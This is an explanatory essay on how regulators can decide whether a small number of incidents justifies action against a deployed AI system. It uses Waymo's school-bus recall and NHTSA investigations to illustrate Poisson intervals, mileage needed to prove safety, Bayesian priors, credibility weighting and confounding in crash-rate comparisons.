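# Deciding when a few incidents justify regulatory action against a deployed AI system

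## The decision a regulator faces and the terms it needs

When something goes wrong with an AI system in public use, a government agency can demand records, open an investigation, require a repair, limit where the system operates or take it out of service. Agencies have long done this with cars, drugs and aircraft. With AI systems, they often have to decide on very little evidence, such as three crashes, one death, or a single alarming failure that hurt nobody. Most of the experience so far comes from automated vehicles, because their operators have counted crashes and miles for years and regulators have had to act on the results. The bodies that oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that run on them, now face the same problem with much less data.

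Take a fleet of automated cars that has driven 20 million miles and had two fatal crashes. The regulator must decide this week what to do, and it doesn't yet know why either crash happened. One of its engineers thinks that two fatal crashes are too many for so few miles. Another doesn't much care about the average and suspects that the cars fail to notice people in dark clothing at night. The agency's lawyer wants to know what harm there would be in waiting a month for the company's logs. They sound as if they disagree, but they are asking different questions:

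- Is the fleet more dangerous than its baseline, which here means human drivers on similar roads?
- Do the cars have a specific fault, something they get wrong in a recognisable kind of situation?
- Is acting now better than waiting for more evidence?

### How the answers come apart

The answers differ in a real case involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October, and Waymo filed a recall in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a narrow fault in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off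 again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm.

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the company's figure is right, the cars are far safer around pedestrians in general than human drivers are, but they still have a fault that could kill a child. Conversely, a fleet that brakes slightly late in a hundred different situations could be worse than human drivers without having any single fault an engineer could identify.

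*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that acceptable safety takes more than a net risk below that of human drivers. It lists several complications, including negligence, equity and risk transfer, where total harm may fall but some of what remains lands on people who did not bear it before. This seems right, at least for the school bus incidents, because a human driver with a clean record still gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus.

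NHTSA's questions often concern a possible fault in a system rather than how its crash rate compares with an average. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists what the agency wants to learn: whether the car used appropriate caution so near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its system to behave in school zones, whether the system keeps to the speed limit there, and what the car did after the impact. Investigators can look for the answers in the car's logs and the system's design without comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers, so a single crash was enough to open the investigation.

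Whether to act now is a separate question, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about it. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) describe the difficulty NHTSA faces in choosing when to investigate. The agency is short of staff and analytical capacity, so it can waste effort on the wrong case or push a manufacturer into a premature recall. But the longer it waits, the longer people use a product that may be unsafe. The school-bus dispute was about this question. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused the suspension because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

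Waymo's software fix did not end the school bus violations. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents and issues safety recommendations, is looking into further incidents with Austin school buses on January 12 and 14, 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known violations came after the date on which Waymo said the fix had reached every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have lowered the rate of violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that the recall covered software from the release of August 20, 2025 up to the release of November 5. The faulty versions therefore ran for less than three months, while the fixed version and its successors had been on the road for about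 a year, so more violations could have occurred in that year even at a lower rate. The later violations do show that the fault, or a very similar one, was still there, and that may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to keep the cars away from school buses.

### The levels of action

A regulator rarely has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a system down. The steps open to it, roughly from mildest to harshest, are:

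- a request for information, in which it asks the company for logs, mileage and software versions
- an investigation, in which its own staff work out what happened and whether it could happen again
- a recall, in which the company must fix every affected vehicle
- a restriction on how many cars may run, or on where, when and how fast they may drive
- a suspension, which takes the whole fleet off the road

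Regulators' real powers are more finely graded than this. NHTSA has several kinds of investigation, including the preliminary evaluation, the longer engineering analysis and the recall query, which checks whether an earlier fix worked (the November 2026 inquiry is a recall query). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let police send a company a formal notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, and let the department limit an operator's fleet size, locations, speed or the weather its cars drive in. A software recall can be milder than the word suggests. By the time Waymo filed its recall report, every affected car already had the new software, and the service kept running.

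How much evidence a regulator needs for each step depends mostly on how burdensome the step would be if the fleet turns out to be fine, and on what could happen in the meantime if it isn't. A request for information takes some of the company's staff time and brings in the records that everyone is missing. An investigation takes more work from both the company and the regulator, but it also produces evidence. A regulator can therefore justify either step with little evidence.

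NHTSA did so with the school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the October investigation, lists one media report, no crashes and no injuries. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Based on that mileage and its talks with the company, NHTSA judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high." There were indeed more incidents. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and public schools in Atlanta recorded six.

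A regulator can also act on a small number of incidents when the harm is severe. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation in June 2026 after a single crash, in which a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* states that there is "no set number" of complaints needed to open an investigation, and describes a process that weighs both how often a possible defect occurs and how much harm it could do.

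Stronger actions require evidence that is the right kind as well as strong enough. A recall needs a fault to fix (the legal standard for a defect is covered later), and an engineer can't identify one from the judgment that two fatal crashes are too many. A restriction also works best when the regulator knows the fault, because the fault suggests what to restrict. Keeping cars off the streets around schools at opening and closing time would prevent few trips, and a documented failure near school buses could justify it even if the fleet's overall record were excellent. If the regulator knows only that the incident rate is worryingly high, it can cap the size of the fleet, but it can't tell which streets or hours to rule out.

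Suspension is the most disruptive option. Passengers lose the service, and some will go back to human drivers, who may be less safe. The fleet also stops accumulating the miles needed to measure how dangerous it is. These are reasons to require stronger evidence before a long suspension, but not to try every milder measure first. If a plausible fault could kill several people before the logs arrive, a regulator may reasonably stop the cars for a week on evidence that would not justify stopping them for a year.

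For the fleet with two fatal crashes, the regulator should ask for the logs and mileage now, and it has good grounds to investigate both crashes. Whether it should do more depends on what the crashes have in common and how much it can infer about the fatal crash rate from two events.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which a deployed system caused harm, contributed to it or nearly did | A car hits a cyclist |
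| Near miss | An incident that could have caused serious harm but did not | A car runs a red light and just misses the cyclist |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which incidents could have occurred | The fleet's 20 million miles |
| Incident rate | The number of incidents divided by exposure | Two fatal crashes per 20 million miles |
| Baseline | The rate against which the regulator judges the system | The fatal crash rate of human drivers on similar roads |
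| Relative risk | The system's incident rate divided by the baseline rate | A value of 3 means three fatal crashes for every one that human drivers would have over the same distance |
| False alarm | A signal of danger from a system that is no worse than the baseline | The fleet is as safe as human drivers, but two crashes come early by bad luck and set off an alarm |
| Missed danger | No signal from a system that is worse than the baseline | The fleet is three times as deadly as human drivers, but by good luck it has had too few crashes for anyone to notice |

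Not everyone counts near misses as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, whose definitions many governments borrow, requires actual harm for an "AI incident", and the EU's AI Act generally requires it for a "serious incident". *Name it to tame it* sets out the OECD's separate term, "AI hazard", for events that "could plausibly lead" to harm. The Atlanta school bus case would most likely be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, so a regulator that had promised to act only on OECD incidents would not have counted it.

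The word "contributed" also needs care. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo's involvement in the death does not establish that it contributed, but a tally of "deaths involving automated cars" would not make that distinction.

A regulator also has to decide whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The answer probably depends on what the regulator wants to know. Austin's 19 violations count as 19 events for calculating a rate, but they may all come from one fault.

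A suitable baseline can be hard to find. US roads had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Those figures count people killed, whereas the fleet's two events are fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people. They also cover every kind of road in the country, and the fleet may drive only in cities. Instead of basing the baseline on human behaviour, a regulator could set a rate it is willing to tolerate, which might be very low for passing stopped school buses.

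### Why AI systems make this harder

Serious events are rare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, far more than the fleet has driven.

Often no one records how much a deployed system is used. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it produces no matching record of miles driven. Lin and colleagues point out that a system with more users will have more failures even if it is no less reliable.

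Reports cover only some incidents. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta bus incident through the press and the Santa Monica child incident through a mandatory company report, and it may never learn of an event that neither route picks up. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

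The software changes, sometimes within weeks. If the company updated its cars after the first fatal crash, some of the 20 million miles were driven with software the cars no longer use.

Every copy of an AI system shares the same faults. When a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in September 2025, the incident was evidence about every car on the same release. A single incident is therefore more informative than one involving a human driver, which is evidence about only that driver. Shared faults also mean that a bad update can put the whole fleet at risk overnight.

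## What a small number of events says about a rate

Two fatal crashes in 20 million miles is a rate of ten per 100 million miles. US roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet's observed rate is about nine times that of human drivers. The fleet's true rate could be much lower or much higher than ten, because luck could have raised or lowered the number of crashes. How far it could be from ten depends on how much such small counts vary by chance.

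### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe these counts with the Poisson model, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when events are rare, independent of one another and occur at a constant rate. The model needs only the expected count, μ, which is the incident rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of exactly k events is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

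Suppose the fleet were exactly as safe as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (the US rate for 2013 and very close to the rate for 2025), and each fatal crash killed one person. It would then be expected to cause 0.218 deaths in 20 million miles. With that number, the formula gives an 80% chance of no deaths, a 17.5% chance of one and a 2.1% chance of two or more.

The Poisson model can still hold when some miles are more dangerous than others. If a mile at night is three times as dangerous as a mile by day, the total count is still Poisson, and its rate is the average over all the miles driven, as long as the mix of day and night miles stays the same.

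Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that each software release can suddenly change a fleet's risk, while the population of human drivers changes gradually. A rate calculated over two years of releases is therefore an average that may not match the risk of any single release.

Incidents caused by the same fault are not independent. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the robotaxis of Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes, all with that one cause, seem to have resulted. In an extreme case, every fault that caused one death would cause a second before anyone fixed it, so deaths would always come in pairs. At the baseline death rate, the chance of two or more deaths in 20 million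 miles would then be about 10% instead of 2%. A regulator who finds that two crashes share a cause has learned something important about the fault, but should treat the count as weaker evidence of a high rate.

### Intervals for small counts

A confidence interval turns the count into a range of rates. For two events, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 7.22 expected events. At an expected count of 0.24, the Poisson probability of two or more events is 2.5%, and at 7.22, the probability of two or fewer is also 2.5%. The same method works for other small counts.

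| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Rate per 100 million miles, if exposure was 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 18 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.1 to 28 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 1.2 to 36 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 3.1 to 44 |
| 5 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 8.1 to 58 |

The fleet's relative risk could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 33. The lower end is just above 1, so the two crashes are some evidence that the fleet is worse than human drivers, but not enough to show whether it is slightly worse or many times worse. These intervals narrow slowly, and even after five events the upper end is seven times the lower.

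If no events have occurred, the rule of three puts the rate at no more than three divided by the exposure, with 95% confidence. The probability of seeing no events when μ are expected is e^(−μ), which equals 5% when μ = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, or roughly 3. (The table has 3.69 for zero events because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end.) If the hypothetical fleet had driven its 20 million miles without a death, its death rate could still have been as high as 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the baseline.

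Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in both Los Angeles and the Atlanta area, because it has had none in either place. It had driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles by June 2026, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In the Atlanta area it had driven 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. At that human rate, the chance of having no such crash over 8.6 million miles is about 15%.

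### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In 2016 the best-known automated fleet was Google's, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for its record to demonstrate its safety. The distance depends on the specific safety claim the record has to support.

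The least demanding version asks how far a fleet must drive without a single failure to show that its failure rate is no higher than some benchmark. If F is the chance of a failure in any given mile, the chance of getting through a mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the chance of n safe miles in a row is R^n. The confidence earned by those miles is C = 1 − R^n, which rearranges to

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

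With C at 95% and F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. The rule of three again gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to more than 420 million.

Any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so the next question is how far it must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. With x failures in n miles, the estimated rate is x/n, and its 95% interval extends about 1.96√x/n to either side. Dividing that margin by the estimate gives a relative error of 1.96/√x, which depends only on the number of failures. An error of 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to accumulate 96 deaths.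 A safer fleet would have to drive even farther to measure its rate as precisely, because its deaths would accumulate more slowly.

The most demanding version asks for proof that the fleet is better than human drivers. Here a regulator can go wrong in two ways, by declaring an ordinary fleet better or by failing to recognise one that is. The probability of avoiding the second mistake is the test's power. More generally, power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference is real. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate, the distance required is

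n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power. For a fleet whose death rate is 20% below the human rate, this comes to 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 brings it down to 5 billion, but the test would then miss the improvement half the time. For a fleet that is only 5% better, the figure is 215 billion.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances shrink:

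| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is at most the benchmark, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is better than human drivers, if truly 20% better (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

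Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before selling the cars, and that regulators would need other kinds of evidence, along with rules designed to change as evidence came in.

They describe their figures as optimistic, partly because they treated the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and has since gone up and come back down. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. Using the 2022 rate slightly raises the hypothetical fleet's chance of two or more deaths, from 2% to 3%.

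The figure of 11 billion miles assumes a small improvement over human drivers, though people often quote it as if it applied to automated driving in general. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would give better than 80% power to detect the difference, based on an exact Poisson calculation. The normal approximation in the formula above isn't reliable here, because there would be only one or two deaths to count. A large company can drive that far in a few years.

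### What the mileage can answer now

Waymo is getting close. In an update dated September 24, 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June, up from 170.7 million at the end of 2025. In those six months, they covered a distance that would have taken RAND's imagined fleet more than four years.

This is enough data on injuries to answer everything Kalra and Paddock asked. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. With 182 events, the relative error is about 15%, better than the 20% RAND wanted, and chance can't explain the gap between the two rates. The human figure may not be a fair comparison, and that is now a larger source of doubt than the number of miles.

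Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With 64 crashes, the rate can be estimated to within about 25%. At the same rate, the present mileage would produce about 350 crashes, which would reduce the error to about 10%. Estimates for individual cities are less certain because they are based on fewer crashes. In Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate, and the researchers note that the sample there was relatively small.

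Almost all the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from the smaller group's crash count, so they aren't unreliable just because Waymo's mileage is tiny next to the trillions of miles Americans drive each year. Waymo tested this using 34 of its own airbag crashes over 71 million miles and varying the number of human miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the uncertainty interval hardly changed.

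Waymo's percentages imply that its fleet had about three crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the 58 as known, the exact interval for three events puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. The fleet is clearly better by this measure, but its rate is still uncertain, since the highest rate in the interval is 14 times the lowest. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report by publication. Three more cases would double the estimated rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

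Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show whether its death rate is below that of human drivers. At the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 2.96 deaths would be expected over Waymo's total distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles RAND calculated was necessary. Understanding AI describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. The serious category includes deaths, so there can have been at most about three fatal crashes, apart from any still marked unknown. Since human drivers would have had about three, a count of one to three is very little evidence that Waymo's rate is higher or lower. With one death, Waymo would need 435 million miles to show that its rate is below the benchmark,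 and with three it would need 711 million. The company accepts that it has too few miles to test fatalities and doesn't report them separately.

These answers also cover only one company, averaged over several years of its software. IIHS notes that no other US operator provides its driverless mileage. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had covered more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage. The average is also less useful to a regulator, who usually wants to know about the software running today. A release that stays on the road for three months at Waymo's recent pace covers about 50 million miles. At the baseline rate, half a death would be expected over that distance, so even a record with no deaths could not show that the release is as safe as a human driver.

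### Why danger can show sooner

Three deaths over those same 50 million miles would be hard to put down to luck, since a fleet at the baseline rate would have at least that many only about 2% of the time. A regulator can find evidence of danger much more easily than a company can prove safety. When the baseline is very low, even a mediocre fleet will probably have no deaths over a short distance, so a death is stronger evidence than the absence of one.

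A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a 5% chance of having at least one death in its first 4.7 million miles. (The chance of at least one death is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number of deaths, and it reaches 5% when μ is 0.051.) A death that early is therefore as unlikely for such a fleet as no deaths over a distance 58 times as long.

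The 2.1% calculated earlier for the fleet with two deaths in 20 million miles is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the fleet were exactly as safe as the baseline. It is valid only if the regulator chose the test beforehand and ran it once. Checking after every crash, or picking the test because of the crashes, makes false alarms more common.

However, only severe danger is likely to be detected quickly. The next table shows the chance that a fleet would set off an alarm at different levels of true relative risk. After 20 million miles, the alarm requires two deaths. After 100 million, it requires four, because three would happen by chance nearly 10% of the time at the baseline rate.

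| True relative risk | Chance of an alarm after 20 million miles | Chance of an alarm after 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no worse than human drivers) | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 18% |
| 3 | 14% | 41% |
| 5 | 30% | 79% |
| 10 | 64% | more than 99% |

Death counts would probably reveal a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers within 20 million miles. A fleet three times as deadly would probably go undetected even after 100 million miles, by which point it would have killed about three people on average, two more than human drivers would have. So if deaths raise no alarm, a regulator can rule out a tenfold death rate fairly soon, but not a tripled one. Injury crashes are far more frequent, so they would usually reveal a tripled rate much earlier, provided that whatever makes the fleet deadlier also makes it injure more people.

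A low count can also be strong evidence of safety if the exposure is large enough. Jang cites an insurance study of Waymo that found two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, a rate 92% below that of human-driven vehicles in the same places. At the human rate, there would have been about 25 claims. If the baseline had instead predicted 0.3 claims over that distance, the same two claims would have been evidence of danger.

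### What the p-value leaves out

The calculation behind the 2.1% assumes that the fleet is as safe as human drivers, so the result can't be the probability that this assumption is true. A regulator who misreads it that way would conclude that the fleet is 98% likely to be dangerous, and could suspend a harmless service. The 95% in a confidence interval, as Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote, describes how often intervals built this way would contain the true rate if someone repeated the whole exercise many times. It isn't the probability that the fleet's relative risk lies between 1.1 and 33, because that particular interval either contains the risk or doesn't.

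The probability that a fleet is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous fleets are. Suppose 1,000 fleets each drive 20 million miles, and 900 of them match human drivers while 100 are five times as deadly. About 19 of the ordinary fleets and 30 of the dangerous ones will have two or more deaths. Nearly two in five of these fleets are therefore no worse than human drivers, even though the p-value was 2%. If half of the 1,000 fleets were dangerous, that share would be only about 6%.

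Nobody has a list of 1,000 fleets, so a regulator that wants the probability of danger has to supply its own judgment of how likely danger was before the crashes. Bayesian statistics is the standard way to combine that judgment with the data.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the regulator believed about the fleet's relative risk, r, before the two deaths. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution Gamma(a, a), which covers all positive values of r and has a mean of 1, the value at which the fleet and human drivers are equally risky. A larger a represents a more confident belief. With a = 1, values of r from near zero to almost 4 are plausible, while with a = 10 nearly all the probability lies between 0.5 and 1.7.

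The Gamma(a, a) prior is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−ar). If the fleet's relative risk is r, the expected number of deaths is 0.22r, and the Poisson probability of exactly two is proportional to r² × e^(−0.22r). Multiplying the two gives r^(a+1) × e^(−(a+0.22)r), which has the form of another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + 2, a + 0.22). So the update adds the two observed deaths to the first parameter and the 0.22 deaths expected at r = 1 to the second.

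| Prior for relative risk | Chance the fleet is worse than baseline, before the deaths | The same chance, after the deaths | Average relative risk after the deaths | Chance it is over 3 after the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 1): open-minded | 37% | 88% | 2.5 | 29% |
| Gamma(10, 10): confident it is close to human | 46% | 67% | 1.2 | under 0.01% |
| Gamma(1, 5): expects a fifth of the human rate | 0.7% | 11% | 0.6 | under 0.01% |

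In both of the first two rows, the fleet is probably worse than human drivers. After two deaths, the probability of this is above one half for every prior of the form Gamma(a, a), however large a is. But the rows differ on whether the fleet could be several times worse, which matters most for a strong action. The chance that the death rate has at least tripled is 29% under the open-minded prior and practically zero under the confident one.

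That confidence would need a good deal of justification. A Gamma(10, 10) prior carries about as much information as a record of ten deaths in 917 million miles. A company that proposed it for a new fleet with 20 million miles behind it would have to explain where the other 900 million miles' worth of knowledge came from. The open-minded prior is worth about 92 million miles, which is still more than the fleet has driven.

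### Who chooses the prior

The main argument will be over the choice of prior. A company could fairly object to the assumption that its cars are no better than human drivers when their injury record is far better. If the regulator accepts a prior centred on a fifth of the human rate, as in the last row of the table, two deaths still raise the probability of danger sixteenfold, but only to 11%.

The company might also cite simulations. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the drivers. It reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such results belong in a prior, but they come from the company's own simulator and cover crashes that humans caused. They provide little evidence about deaths that a human driver would never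 have caused, which may be the ones a regulator is worried about. An excellent injury record has a similar weakness, because a gain in one kind of harm need not carry over to another. Waymo's advantage ranges from 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections to 48% fewer in front-to-rear collisions.

Researchers have looked for ways to use prior evidence without trusting all of it. Some replies to the argument about mileage used Conservative Bayesian Inference, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes as a simplified form of Bayesian reasoning that avoids errors that would overestimate safety. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that many assessment methods need fully specified priors, detailed data or validated simulations, and considers which cautious claims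 are still justified when a fleet's logs are too coarse for that. This caution suits a decision to approve a system. In a decision to take one off the road, it makes false alarms more likely, which is acceptable for a request for records but harder to defend for a long suspension.

Settling the prior before anything goes wrong is probably the best protection against choosing a convenient one. A regulator could publish its prior when it authorises a fleet, hear the company's objections then, and commit to updating it by the same arithmetic after each death. It could also run the calculation with several priors. If they all support the same action, the regulator doesn't need to decide which is right. For the fleet with two deaths, the three rows disagree about suspension, but all of them justify asking for logs and investigating, since even an 11% chance that the fleet is deadlier than human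 drivers is worth some staff time.

### Borrowing from similar fleets

Insurers have dealt with this problem for a long time, because they must set a price for customers who have had few claims or none. Their method, called credibility weighting, takes a weighted average of the customer's own record and the record of a larger group:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate

The weight Z runs from 0 to 1. In the standard version, named after the actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub, Z = w / (w + K), where w is the customer's exposure. K is the variation of each customer's results around that customer's own average, divided by the variation between customers' averages. A long record gets a high weight, and so does a short one if customers differ a lot from each other and each customer's results are steady.

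The gamma calculation already works this way. Its average relative risk after the two deaths is a blend of the fleet's own figure of 9.2 and the prior's figure of 1. The fleet's figure gets a weight of Z = 0.218 / (a + 0.218), which is 18% when a is 1 and 2% when a is 10. Credibility theory adds a way to estimate a from the differences between real fleets instead of choosing it by judgment.

Jang tried this with 648 crashes that Waymo had reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix, which had the most miles, got a weight of 0.46 for its own record, while Austin got 0.12. Austin had 10.15 reported crashes per million miles, compared with 5.59 for the group, and its blended estimate was 6.12. The weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts as much as the group's.

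Austin got a low weight even though it had 74 crashes, enough under the Poisson model to measure its rate to within about 23%. Jang measured how much the rates within cities varied between software versions and quarters, rather than assuming Poisson variation, and they evidently varied far more than chance would explain. Some of this variation could be an artefact, because Jang estimated the miles by interpolating between Waymo's published totals. But if most of it is real, a precise estimate of last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's.

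Using a single rate for all cities also works poorly. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, a single-rate model did far worse than models that let the rates differ. Predicting the rate in a new city from data on other cities is harder still. Jang's model gave typical rates of 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles for Miami, Boston and Denver, although none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. A regulator that used those forecasts as a baseline would judge almost every city dangerous. The range for Miami, from 0.05 to 11, better reflects how little was known about the rate there.

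Credibility weighting also suits an insurer's purpose better than a regulator's. An insurer can tolerate being wrong about individual customers if its prices are right on average. A regulator is looking for unusual fleets, and the method pulls their estimated rates towards the group average. If Austin's cars crashed nearly twice as often as the rest, the blended figure would hide most of the difference. So a regulator can reasonably use similar fleets to judge how surprising two deaths are, while still looking at the fleet's own unblended rate.

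There is also little data to borrow from yet. Only one operator in the US publishes the mileage that the method requires, and it runs the same software in all its cities, so they may share the same faults. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

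## Comparing an automated system's crash rate with human drivers'

Suppose that every driver, human or automated, has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 per million in cities. An automated fleet does 90% of its driving on highways, while human drivers do half of theirs there. The overall rates per million miles are then

fleet: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

human drivers: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25

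The fleet appears to have 48% fewer crashes, although it is no safer than a human driver on any road. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that another difference between two groups, here the roads they drive on, distorts the comparison.

Confounding can also hide danger. If the fleet crashed 50% more often than human drivers on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be 0.975, still 22% below the human rate. A robotaxi fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers but worked only in cities would have a rate of 2 and look 60% worse. Driving more miles would only narrow the confidence interval around the distorted figure. Comparing the rates separately for each kind of road does help, as does calculating what the human rate would be if people drove the fleet's mix of roads (0.65 in this example). Both methods need mileage by road type for the fleet and for human drivers, and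 often nobody has that data.

### What has to match

In 2025 researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which covers the problems in such comparisons and ways to address them. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, a study should match its crash outcomes to its measures of exposure and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. The next table gives examples of what can go wrong. The Tesla figures come from a Reuters investigation (2026), and the others come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

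| What has to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Road type | Human drivers had 22% of their police-reported crashes on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the study |
| Place | Away from freeways, human drivers have 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles around Phoenix and 2.40 around San Francisco |
| Vehicle type and age | The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking |
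| Time of day | 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers', perhaps because robotaxis do more of their driving at night |
| Crash severity | Tow trucks remove many cars whose airbags never went off, so the same driver will have fewer airbag crashes than tow-away crashes |
| Fault | A company that leaves out crashes other people caused has to leave them out of the human rate too |
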